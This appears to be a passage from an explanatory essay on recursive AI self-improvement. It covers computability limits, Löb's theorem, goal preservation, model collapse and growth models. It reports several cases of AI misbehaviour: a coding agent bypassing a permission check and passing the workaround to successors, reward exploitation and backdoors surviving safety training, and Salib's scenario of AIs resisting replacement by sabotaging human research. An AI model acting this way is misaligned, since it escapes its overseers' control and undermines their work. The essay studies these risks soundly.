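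Limits of limits reach further, by one jump for each limit. An AI agent that improves its improver, then the improver's improver, and so on, need not gain reach in this way. Lu considers one such system, Metaⁿ, which keeps building new layers of problem-solving on top of the old ones until a stopping rule is met. Because it stops, the simulation theorem applies, however many layers it builds.

### When a successor's reach is strictly greater

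Lu also gives conditions under which a successor with resources B can decide strictly more than a predecessor with resources A. There must be a task D that no program could decide from A but some program can decide from B, and B must preserve everything that A made possible:

$$D \not\leq_T A, \qquad D \leq_T B, \qquad A \leq_T B$$

The new class must contain a task that the old one lacks, because otherwise D would have been decidable from A. Without preservation, B might gain D and lose something else, and then neither class would contain the other. The simplest successor that meets the conditions keeps A and gets permanent access to an oracle that $\mathcal{C}(A)$ does not contain. Its design need not be more sophisticated than A's.

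Experiments cannot establish the first condition, because it concerns every program that anyone could write, and a failed test is evidence only about the model that failed. Lu proves that even a very long test would not help, because any finite list of questions and answers fits both some set that an ordinary program can decide and some set that is as hard as A′. To construct them, one takes an easy set and a hard set and overwrites the listed entries, which does not change how hard either set is because a program can store finitely many corrections. A company could therefore show that its new model solves far more problems than the old one, but it could not show from benchmark scores alone that the model had moved to a larger class.

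### Learning a rule well enough to do without the teacher

Much of what people want from self-improvement does not require a larger class. In Lu's main example, an agent has to learn a hidden rule about bit strings by asking a teacher, until it no longer needs the teacher. The rule picks out some positions in the string and outputs 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. For three bits there are eight possible rules.

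Suppose the agent asks about 100, 010 and 110, and the teacher replies 1, 0 and 1. The first reply shows that the rule uses position 1, and the second shows that it does not use position 2. The third reply was predictable, because 110 combines the first two strings and its answer must combine their answers. The three queries have therefore produced only two facts, and two candidate rules remain, one that uses position 1 alone and one that uses positions 1 and 3. These rules disagree on exactly the strings that end in 1, so asking about 001 settles which is right.

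In general, strings of d bits require d independent queries, meaning that no query is a combination of the others. Fewer can't be enough, because there are $2^d$ rules and each reply at best halves the number that remain. The agent can therefore tell when it has finished by counting its independent queries. It can then stop querying the teacher and answer correctly on every input, including strings it has never seen. It can also rewrite its query-choosing program along the way, since what it learns depends only on the queries and replies. The agent has gained a real ability, but the rule it learned was already in $\mathcal{C}(A)$ before it made any queries.

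The agent can rely on the count only because someone has told it what form the rule takes and which independent queries cover all the inputs. Those queries are obvious when the inputs are plain bit strings, but Lu proves that when arbitrary programs describe the inputs, working out the queries is in general as hard as the halting problem for machines with A.

Lu then compared six ways of choosing when to dismiss the teacher, on simulated tasks with strings of 8, 12 or 16 bits. In one version, nine inputs in ten came from a common subset containing a quarter of the possible strings, and the rest came from the full range. The results for 600 tasks were:

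| When the agent dismisses the teacher | Teacher dismissed | Dismissed with error above 2% | Average replies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| After d random examples | 100% | 65.3% | 12 |
| After 2d random examples | 100% | 33.8% | 24 |
| After its predictions twice stay the same | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 |
| After 252 fresh examples without an error | 88.0% | 0% | 1,033 |
| After d independent random examples | 76.0% | 0% | 29 |
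| After d independent queries from a supplied list | 100% | 0% | 12 |

Stable predictions were a poor signal that the agent no longer needed the teacher. In nearly a third of the tasks, the agent dismissed the teacher too soon because its answers had stopped changing. In those cases it was right about the common strings but wrong about half of the inputs drawn from the full range, for a total error of 5%. Testing on fresh examples prevented these mistakes but used 86 times as many replies as the supplied list.

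When only one input in a hundred came from the full range, agents that dismissed the teacher after 2d examples never had an error above 2%. But their average error of 0.35% implies that about 70% of the learned rules were still wrong somewhere. The agents that waited for d independent random examples got them in fewer than 5% of tasks before reaching the limit on replies. These are tiny symbolic learners with a teacher that is never wrong, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The results do show how many replies a learner can need to find out that its learning is complete when nobody has supplied the right questions.

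Lu also shows how easily researchers could misread a similar test on a real model. Suppose a model gets 40% of problems right alone, and a helper corrects half of its errors, which raises the score to 70%. A later version gets 80% alone and 90% with the same helper. The helper still corrects half of the errors, but its benefit has fallen from 30 points to 10 because there are fewer errors to correct. Researchers could take the smaller benefit as evidence that the model has absorbed the helper's skill, when the model may have improved for unrelated reasons.

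### Improvement without a larger class

Since $\mathcal{C}(A)$ takes no account of time, memory or cost, its boundary places no limit on speed, efficiency or practical skill. In Lu's example, an agent has a slow but reliable program for some task, and at stage t it caches the answers for every number from 0 to t. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever, while every version of the agent stays in the same class. Similarly, a chess program that examines every possible continuation would play perfectly given enough time, so computability does not distinguish a beginner's program from the best possible player.

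Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the theoretical literature. They distinguish recursive from unbounded self-improvement and hold that without new external resources, theory permits only "bounded self-refinement". The distinction is good, but there is no limit to the number of questions the agent can come to answer quickly from its growing cache, although fixed resources do limit the set of questions it could ever decide.

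Good's argument requires machines that surpass people at designing machines. None of Lu's theorems shows that this skill is beyond the class of computers we have today. A machine could beat people at every intellectual activity even if an ordinary program with unlimited time could decide every task the machine can. Fixed-resource closure is therefore a weak objection to an intelligence explosion, and older arguments that treat computability as a strong objection need another premise.

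### Arguments that self-improvement is impossible

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects many such arguments, including a proof by contradiction. The proof assumes that a program cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting is then part of how the first program solves the problem, so the first program can solve it, which contradicts the assumption.

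This proof uses "can solve" in two senses. If it means solving the problem eventually, by any route, then self-revision adds nothing, as the simulation theorem shows. If it means solving the problem in the next hour, a successor may well succeed where its predecessor couldn't, and the contradiction disappears. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this sort of reasoning to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a remarkable physicist.

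Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, according to which no program can tell, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. So no self-improving system can have a test of intelligence that works on every possible successor. But the system only has to judge the successors it considers, and it can reject any it can't assess. Yampolskiy accepts that programs written for a specific purpose can avoid the theorem, and raises a more practical difficulty. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, someone has to decide which is the improvement.

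#### Complexity

Another group of arguments relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. If a program p writes a program q without outside input, running p is one way to produce q, so q's complexity can exceed p's by only a small constant. A Twitter user, atroyn, inferred from this that recursive self-improvement is impossible, assuming that a program that predicts the world better must be more complex.

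*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that better predictors are often simpler. An ideal reasoner might need only a short description, while a bad one may need a long one because of all its particular mistakes. One commenter compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and joins them with straight lines. The second uses the equation of a parabola, and it is shorter and predicts better. As *Complexity and Intelligence* points out, adding random bits to a program also makes it more complex, but nobody would expect that to make it more intelligent.

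A more charitable reading is that atroyn assumed p is already the shortest program with its level of accuracy, so any more accurate program would have to be longer. This assumption probably doesn't hold for actual AI systems, since the first self-improving AI that people write is very unlikely to be the shortest possible program of its quality.

Yampolskiy reports a related result by Mahoney. In a series of programs that each write the next, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because the first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth. A million rounds add only about 20 bits to the description. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives a good counterexample. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games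 by playing against itself, has almost the same complexity after one game as after 10²⁰ games, because the source code differs only in the number of games to play, but it plays Go much better after 10²⁰ games.

#### Information

The same commenter thought that atroyn was right about one thing, which is that some facts have to be observed. If someone flips a coin and hides it, no program can learn the result by building a more intelligent successor. Zenil and colleagues state the general principle, the data-processing inequality:

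$$I(M;Y) \leq I(M;D,B)$$

Here M is an unknown mechanism in the world, D is a system's data about it, B is the system's background knowledge, and Y is whatever the system works out from D and B. The inequality means that Y cannot contain more information about M than D and B together do.

This leaves a lot of room for improvement, because a system rarely extracts all the information it has. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a long row of zeros that contains a single 1. With 1,024 positions, the row holds 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A program with time to inspect only half the positions learns 5.5 bits on average. A faster program can learn all 10 from the same row without violating the inequality.

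Chen and colleagues describe the work of Zenil's group as an impossibility result: a language model that trains itself needs either symbolic methods or an endless stream of outside information. Zenil and colleagues now call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", and they have withdrawn the claim that the share of outside data must stay above some minimum. In their model, a system mixes a fraction of real data into each round of training. The original error disappears if these fractions add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, even though the fractions themselves approach zero. If the fractions are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, half of the error remains.

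Self-revision has much worse prospects without outside data, correction or selection. If each generation only copies the frequencies in 1,000 samples from the previous one, expected diversity falls by 0.1% per generation and halves after about 700 generations. This calculation does not apply to a system that keeps its old data or tests its outputs.

The paper discussed in the forum thread *Don't Fear the Reaper* also argues against an intelligence explosion, in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A commenter there noted that the paper concedes this is "not a decisive argument" against the possibility.

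#### Hierarchies of intelligence

Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, places minds in an infinite hierarchy and argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in the class Σ₂. This class contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y, a given condition holds?", where a program can check the condition for any particular x and y. Some of these problems grow in difficulty faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to reach superintelligence.

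Superintelligence in this sense is much more than Good had in mind. According to Yampolskiy, Wiedermann expects future machines to solve the problems that people can solve, but much faster and more reliably. Such machines could transform AI research without leaving the human part of the hierarchy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats Mahoney's and Wiedermann's results as limits within which recursive self-improvement can still happen. Yampolskiy takes much the same view of upper limits in general, including the physical limits on computers. Present systems are probably very far below these limits, so self-improvement that eventually stopped could still produce what would look to us like superintelligence.

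Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* offers a different kind of evidence against an explosion. Its agents make no observations and prove theorems forever. Alexander measures their intelligence in ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity, and proves that if one agent knows another's program and knows that everything the other believes is true, the first is more intelligent. A chain of agents in which each knows this about the next must therefore end, because intelligence falls at every step and ordinals cannot decrease forever.

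An AI that designed its successor and could vouch for all of the successor's beliefs would therefore be more intelligent than the successor, whereas an intelligence explosion requires successors that are more intelligent than their designers. But engineers routinely build programs without being able to vouch for everything they will output. A designer that tests its successor, or proves only a few important facts about it, does not fully endorse it in Alexander's sense, so the theorem does not rule out a more intelligent successor.

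## Whether a successor keeps the abilities and goals of its predecessor

Even if a designer can't vouch for everything its successor will believe, it may want to know that the successor keeps the abilities and goals that the stability premise requires. If a successor loses its skill at AI research, its makers will probably notice because it will do worse on their tests. But if its goals change, it may do just as well on the tests and then build a more capable successor whose goals are even further from the original ones. Goal drift can therefore make the process dangerous without stopping improvement.

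Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, is an early example of self-improvement going wrong. It produced a rule that did nothing except raise the value the program assigned to that rule. One way to prevent such changes is to accept only revisions that are proven to help.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program on this principle. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its assumptions about the environment and its utility function, the quantity it tries to maximize. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from time t until the end of its life at T:

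$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(τ) the reward at time τ, and μ the probability distribution that governs the environment. The searcher writes candidate replacement programs and searches for a proof that switching to a candidate at a particular time yields higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds one, it runs the candidate, which may rewrite all the software, including the searcher.

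A machine that keeps its current code continues to search for rewrites, so the value of not switching includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose one rewrite would save 5% of the machine's running time but would rule out another that it would find a minute later and that would save half. Switching to the first is then worse than waiting, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove that switching is better. This is the idea behind Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which states that any rewrite the machine adopts is better than continuing to look for alternatives.

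Some of these proofs are easy because the machine only has to show which option is better, not calculate the value of either. For example, a rewrite is clearly worthwhile if it doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime to carry out. Other useful rewrites have no proof, or none that can be found in time, and the machine must ignore them. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, since people cannot do much without a proof either, but people routinely adopt new training methods because they did well in tests. Recent systems modeled on the Gödel machine also judge their rewrites by statistics and benchmarks, according to Zhang and colleagues.

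The proof requirement protects goals as well as abilities, because the machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function. It would not adopt a new goal merely because its successor could satisfy it more easily. However, a proof that a rewrite is good must also cover the further rewrites that the successor will make based on its own proofs.

### Why a prover cannot simply trust its successor

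Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. An agent's properties tile if the agent has no motive to change them, so that they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor.

Suppose that agent 1 acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building agent 2, which follows the same rule with the same system but is faster and will think of actions that never occurred to agent 1. Agent 1 cannot check those actions in advance, so it has to rely on a general argument: agent 2 will act only if T proves that the action achieves the goal, and whatever T proves is true, so the action will achieve the goal.

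The trouble is the claim that whatever T proves is true. Write □φ for "T proves φ". To trust agent 2, agent 1 must prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "this action achieves the goal". Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The argument has five steps:

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. By the method that Gödel used for self-referring sentences, construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
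2. Reason inside T. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can also check its own proofs, so it proves that it proves ψ. Putting these together, it proves φ. So T has established □ψ → □φ.
3. By the assumption, □φ → φ. So T has established □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can check that proof too, which gives □ψ. With step 3, this gives φ.

Agent 1 can therefore trust the system T about an action only if it could have proved directly that the action works. If it adopted the rule that everything T proves is true, it could prove every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same derivation makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of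 those logics.

An agent that uses a stronger proof system can approve a successor that uses a weaker one. If agent 1 uses T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can approve an agent 2 that uses plain T, but agent 2 cannot approve another agent like itself. An agent that started with a hundred such axioms, each covering T and the axioms before it, could approve a chain of only a hundred successors, each able to prove less than the one before. The successors could still be faster, but a process that is supposed to go on indefinitely should not weaken its proof system at every step.

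### Ways around the obstacle

One remedy is to restrict what the successor may do. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the successor may think but not act. Its predecessor then only has to decide whether to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than trusting every conclusion the successor might reach. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean making part of its code off limits. The protected part would never improve, and could become a bottleneck.

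Another remedy is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two systems that avoid Löb's theorem while keeping what it presents as a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such system must give up at least one principle used in Löb's argument.

A third approach does not require proof for trust. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers procedures that estimate a quantity from the arguments found so far and revise the estimate when better arguments turn up. Such a procedure could raise its estimate when given information that a good argument for a higher figure exists, before it is given the argument. People treat a well-informed colleague's opinion in much the same way. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule out this kind of self-trust, because the conclusion can always be corrected.

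However, the absence of an obstacle does not show that an agent will trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. The results assume a fair world, meaning one where an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how its code is written. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is then another plan that produces the same behavior without it. Both plans have the same expected utility, so an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself.

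Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines all the agent's actions, so no version of the agent has to trust another. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will choose green with probability q, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it chooses red whenever q is below one third. It could then do better by rewriting itself.

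The proof that the one-action-at-a-time agent tiles assumes that there are no such traps, which the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". The theorems also concern changes to an agent's choices while its ability to think stays fixed, so they show little about whether an agent would trust a successor that reasons better than it does.

### When a rational agent would keep its goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In their model, every action consists of a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step.

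One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and the agent weights each step at 90% of the one before. Honest play is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while any future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 under the new function.

Whether the agent exploits the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. If it uses the utility function it will have by then, it expects 10 with the change and 5 without it, so it makes the change. If it uses its current function and foresees that its altered self will stop trying to win, it expects close to 0 from the change and refuses. If it uses its current function but doesn't foresee that the change will affect its play, it expects 5 either way and may make the change.

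Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy under which it does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that all its optimal policies are essentially of this kind. The agent needs no penalty for modifying itself, which is useful because a penalty might also discourage harmless changes, such as making its code faster.

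This supports Omohundro's argument as it applies to the model's ideal agent, which always chooses optimally by its own beliefs and gets exactly the utility function it selects. Developers of neural networks can't select goals so precisely, since they choose the training signal and the goals emerge from training. Preserving a goal also doesn't make it a good one. The chess agent's original goal is to receive reward, and an agent that kept that goal might still tamper with the source of the reward.

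### Whether the problem needs solving in advance

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in November 2014 that researchers probably don't need a theory of stable self-improvement before they build human-level AI. He reasoned that an AI that shared our values and estimated things as well as we do would be no more likely than people to misjudge whether a proposed successor would do good. It would not need a proof of its own soundness, since people have no such proof and trust their own judgement because of its track record.

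Christiano also disputed the argument that the process would need extreme reliability because it would involve billions of changes. Developers can collect small changes and test them together. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by almost 14, so there may be only tens of transitions that matter. At each one, the old system can monitor the new one to check that it behaves as intended.

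The main objection was that the AI's abilities might be uneven. A system specialized in mathematics and computer science could become good at redesigning itself before it was any good at judging whether a redesign preserved its goals. Christiano agreed that this gap could exist but thought it unlikely that an AI would understand what made it capable without understanding what gave it the right goals.

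*Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to Christiano, described a significant shift toward a version of his plan. In this version, people build an AI that is human-level at mathematical philosophy, let it improve some tens of times, and then have it invent a framework reliable enough for an intelligence explosion. The first worry was that such an AI would be too hard to create. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a commenter defended work on Löb's theorem while granting that whoever built a safe AI might solve the problem along the way. The commenter argued that crisp problems are rare and that researchers learn about self-modification by working on one.

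Developments since then support the worry about uneven abilities. Models have improved fastest on tasks with checkable results, and no test suite can fully check whether a successor has kept its predecessor's goals. Christiano's argument still holds if the first AI to do most of the design work shares our values and has judgment as good as people's, but much of the difficulty lies in building such an AI.

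### How successors lose abilities

Most AI systems change through training, without any proof that the successor will keep its predecessor's abilities or goals. In 2024, Shumailov and others described *model collapse*, the decline that sets in when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Zhang and colleagues summarize this research as showing that the output becomes less varied and whole types of content disappear.

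Rare content tends to be lost first when a model learns from its predecessor's output. Suppose a model states a certain fact in one text out of a thousand, and its successor learns from a thousand of the model's texts. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor with no other source cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later generation trained the same way. A fact that appears in one text out of ten is practically certain to be in the successor's training texts.

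Dohmatob and others, also in 2024, found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. More data reduces the errors that come from having too few examples, but if a fixed share of the data has the same flaw, the number of flawed examples grows in proportion to the set. A loop that filters its training data with a reliable test need not decline in this way.

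Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network gets worse at old tasks while it learns new ones. For example, a model might have a single adjustable number, w, with an error of w² on the first task and (w − 1)² on the second. Training on the first task sets w to 0, which brings the error on that task to 0. Training on the second then moves w to 1, which raises the error on the first to 1. Training on both at the same time leaves w at 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on each. With a second adjustable number, the model could do both perfectly. Real networks have billions of parameters, but many tasks share them, so training on one task can still make the network worse at another.

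The obvious safeguard against losing old abilities is to test for them before accepting a change. PowerPlay, an early self-improving system, looked for new problems to solve while preserving its solutions to old ones. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe it as a precursor of current work. Such tests cover only the abilities someone thought to test, and the most important ability for recursive self-improvement is making further improvements.

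In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between the agents' scores on coding benchmarks and their potential for further self-improvement. Earlier systems favored the highest-scoring agents as parents of the next generation. Selecting this way can mean keeping an agent that has little room to improve and discarding one whose descendants would have been better. Estimating an agent's potential from its whole line of descendants avoids some of this error but takes more testing.

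### How much noise a self-improving system can tolerate

The Variance Inequality, a theorem from 2025, treats a self-improving system as a generator that produces candidates, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the model based on the scores. Under the theorem, the system's ability rises if the combined noise of generation and verification is small enough. How small depends on the size of the update and the curvature of the ability scale, which is how quickly the direction of improvement changes as the model changes.

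A textbook calculation for noisy optimization shows the idea. Let G be the slope of ability at the current model, η the size of the step, L the greatest curvature, and σ² the variance of the noise from each source. If the updates point straight uphill on average and the two kinds of noise are independent, then

$$\text{expected gain} \;\geq\; \eta G^2 - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(G^2 + \sigma_{\text{gen}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ver}}^2\right)$$

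The first term is the progress from moving uphill. The second is the most progress that overshooting and noise can undo. With L = 1, η = 0.1 and G² = 1, the bound is positive as long as the total noise variance is below 19. If the easy improvements have already been made and G² has fallen to 0.1, the limit drops to 1.9, and a noise variance of 4, which was within the earlier limit, is now too large for the guarantee. Cutting the step to 0.04 raises the limit to 4.9 and restores the guarantee, but it slows progress. A system that improved steadily at first can therefore become unstable later even though its verifier has not got worse.

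The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a system that violates it may still improve. It also requires that ability be a single smooth quantity and that the errors average out. If a verifier consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, the updates push the system in the wrong direction, and reducing the noise would only make them do so more reliably. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* gives a related proof that small models that check their own reasoning improve if their checking errors are suitably bounded. Neither result covers goals, so a system could meet either condition and steadily improve at the measured task while losing a safeguard that the verifier did not measure.

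### How goals can drift while abilities improve

Suppose each update makes a system 10% better at its tasks and has a 5% chance of removing some safeguard that the tests don't cover. After 20 updates the system is 6.7 times as capable, and the safeguard has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of still being there. No test result would have given the developers a reason to stop. The 5% is invented, and real failures may not be independent, but the example requires only that updates are selected for performance and that the safeguard does not affect performance.

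Gong and colleagues describe how a coding agent could pass a failure on to a successor model. The agent finds a workaround that bypasses a permission check. The failure ends there if the agent keeps no record of it, but persists if the agent stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again. A model trained on the agent's work may then inherit the workaround, and deleting the original skill would not remove it from that model.

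Researchers have found evidence for several steps of this process. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which a narrow change in training affected a model's behavior much more widely, and others in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards went on to misbehave in other ways. Hidden behaviors that researchers planted in models survived later safety training. In work on "subliminal learning", one model passed a trait to another through generated data in which the trait was not explicit.

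Gong and colleagues also caution that such experiments do not by themselves show goals drifting over a series of updates. Researchers would have to test the intermediate versions and trace how each change reached the next one, since descendants can share a fault because of a common cause. Collapse and forgetting are not safety failures in themselves, since a model can forget French without becoming dangerous. There is good evidence that training can alter goals and that the changes can last and spread, but much less about how far they add up when a system improves itself many times.

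Developers can reduce the risk by accepting an update only if it passes safety tests, so that a candidate that bypasses permissions fails however well it does the task. This becomes harder when the evaluator changes too. If developers revise the evaluator using outputs it approved earlier, it may miss more problems with each round.

### Why an AI might refuse to build a successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that self-improvement is less likely than people assume because goals are difficult to preserve. An AI has reason to become more capable so that it can achieve its goals, but a successor with different goals would compete with it and probably win. A capable AI would recognize this and decline to build a successor until it knew how to align one with its own goals. Like the stable agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, Salib's AI judges the future by its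 current goals, but unlike that agent, it can't simply choose what its successor will want.

Giving a successor the same training objective does not guarantee that it will have the same goals as its predecessor. Suppose people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal, since that is how it always earned the reward. It trains a successor with the same objective, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor is better by the original objective, but the first AI would consider it a failure because it uses up metal without bending it.

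Salib supports this with a 2022 experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests. Only opening chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The argument also depends on the order in which abilities appear. Salib expects AI to recognize the danger from a successor first, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn to align a successor. Recognizing the danger takes little more than understanding that another agent may have different goals, whereas self-improvement also requires expertise in machine learning. An aligned and capable AI is a special case of a capable AI, so it should be harder to build. Salib therefore predicts that AI capabilities will plateau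 at roughly human level, at least if the AIs can influence the outcome. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, the AIs would have no reason to delay improving themselves, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

One reply is that an AI could improve without changing its goals, by running on faster chips, making copies of itself or adopting algorithms that it has proved equivalent to the old ones. Salib answers that a copy whose goal refers to itself, such as "maximize the metal that I bend", competes with the original, and that much faster thinking might bring new priorities. The point about copies applies only to goals of that kind, because an AI that wants more metal bent, whoever bends it, has no conflict with an exact copy. Others objected that an AI that modifies itself does not create a rival. Salib replied in a forum comment, under the name petersalib, that the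 modified AI may still not share the original's goals and would not want to change back.

An AI might build a successor even if it can't guarantee that the successor will share its goal. Suppose the AI can achieve 10 units of its goal by itself, while a successor would achieve 100 if aligned with that goal and 0 if not. On average, the AI gains by building the successor whenever the chance of alignment is above 10%. If it expects people to replace it soon anyway, it would achieve less by itself, so the threshold is lower. Salib also recognizes the threat of replacement, but concludes that AIs might cooperate to sabotage people's research by adding bugs or spoiling data.

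*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues, contrary to Salib, that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence. It adds that they won't necessarily change themselves in ways that people would like.

An AI's own wishes may not decide whether it helps build a successor, because companies already direct AI agents to work on the next generation of models. Salib's argument doesn't cover systems that people use as tools to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals, though Salib considers them a serious danger. The argument also doesn't show that a cautious AI could stop a less cautious one. If some AIs refuse to build successors they can't align and others don't care what their successors want, the second kind will build the successors,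 and each generation will come from systems that made no effort to preserve their goals.

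## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

A successor that keeps all of its predecessor's skill may still face harder research problems, because earlier systems have already made the easy discoveries, but it is also a better researcher. The gains premise depends on how these two effects compare, which economists have a standard model for analyzing.

### The standard growth model

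Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same result takes half as much computing. Let L be the amount of research labor. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects duplication of effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at once produce only about 1.5 times as much ($2^{0.6}$). The exponent β, which is above 0, reflects ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$.

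In Jones's theory, technology keeps growing at a steady rate only because a growing population supplies more and more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can. The amount of AI labor is then the compute available to run it, C, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA gives

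$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute stays fixed, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is a constant, k, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}, \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. More AI labor raises r by λ, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by β. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger.

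Ord replaces L with CA, following a 2026 working paper by Davidson and others, and points out that this describes an explosion of labor, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. This model may therefore give a lower bound on what AI could do, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If β is 0.5, r is 1.1, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.1}$, or about 1.07. The second doubling takes 0.93 years and the third 0.87. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8, and the second and third doublings take 1.15 and 1.32 years. The differences add up:

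| Exponent | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.1 | 7.5 years | 11.2 years |
| r = 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| r = 0.8 | 20 years | 101 years |

When r is 1.1, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 15 years. This is a mathematical singularity, so the model must stop matching reality before then.

When r is 0.8, progress slows but never stops, and efficiency eventually exceeds any given level. So the gains premise can still hold when ideas get harder to find faster than AI can compensate, but this is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

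Feedback can also greatly speed up progress when r is below 1 if compute keeps growing. Efficiency grows at a steady rate when λ times the growth rate of labor equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a human research workforce that grows by 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of 7.5% a year. If AI does the research and compute grows by 10% a year, labor grows by 10% plus the growth rate of efficiency, g. Solving 0.6 × (10% + g) = 0.8 × g shows that efficiency growth stays at 30% a year, four times the rate with human researchers.

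### Estimates of the returns to software research

Many authors use r for the ratio λ/β rather than for the exponent 1 + λ − β. In the two cases above, the ratio is 1.2 where the exponent is 1.1, and 0.75 where the exponent is 0.8. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise the numbers are not interchangeable.

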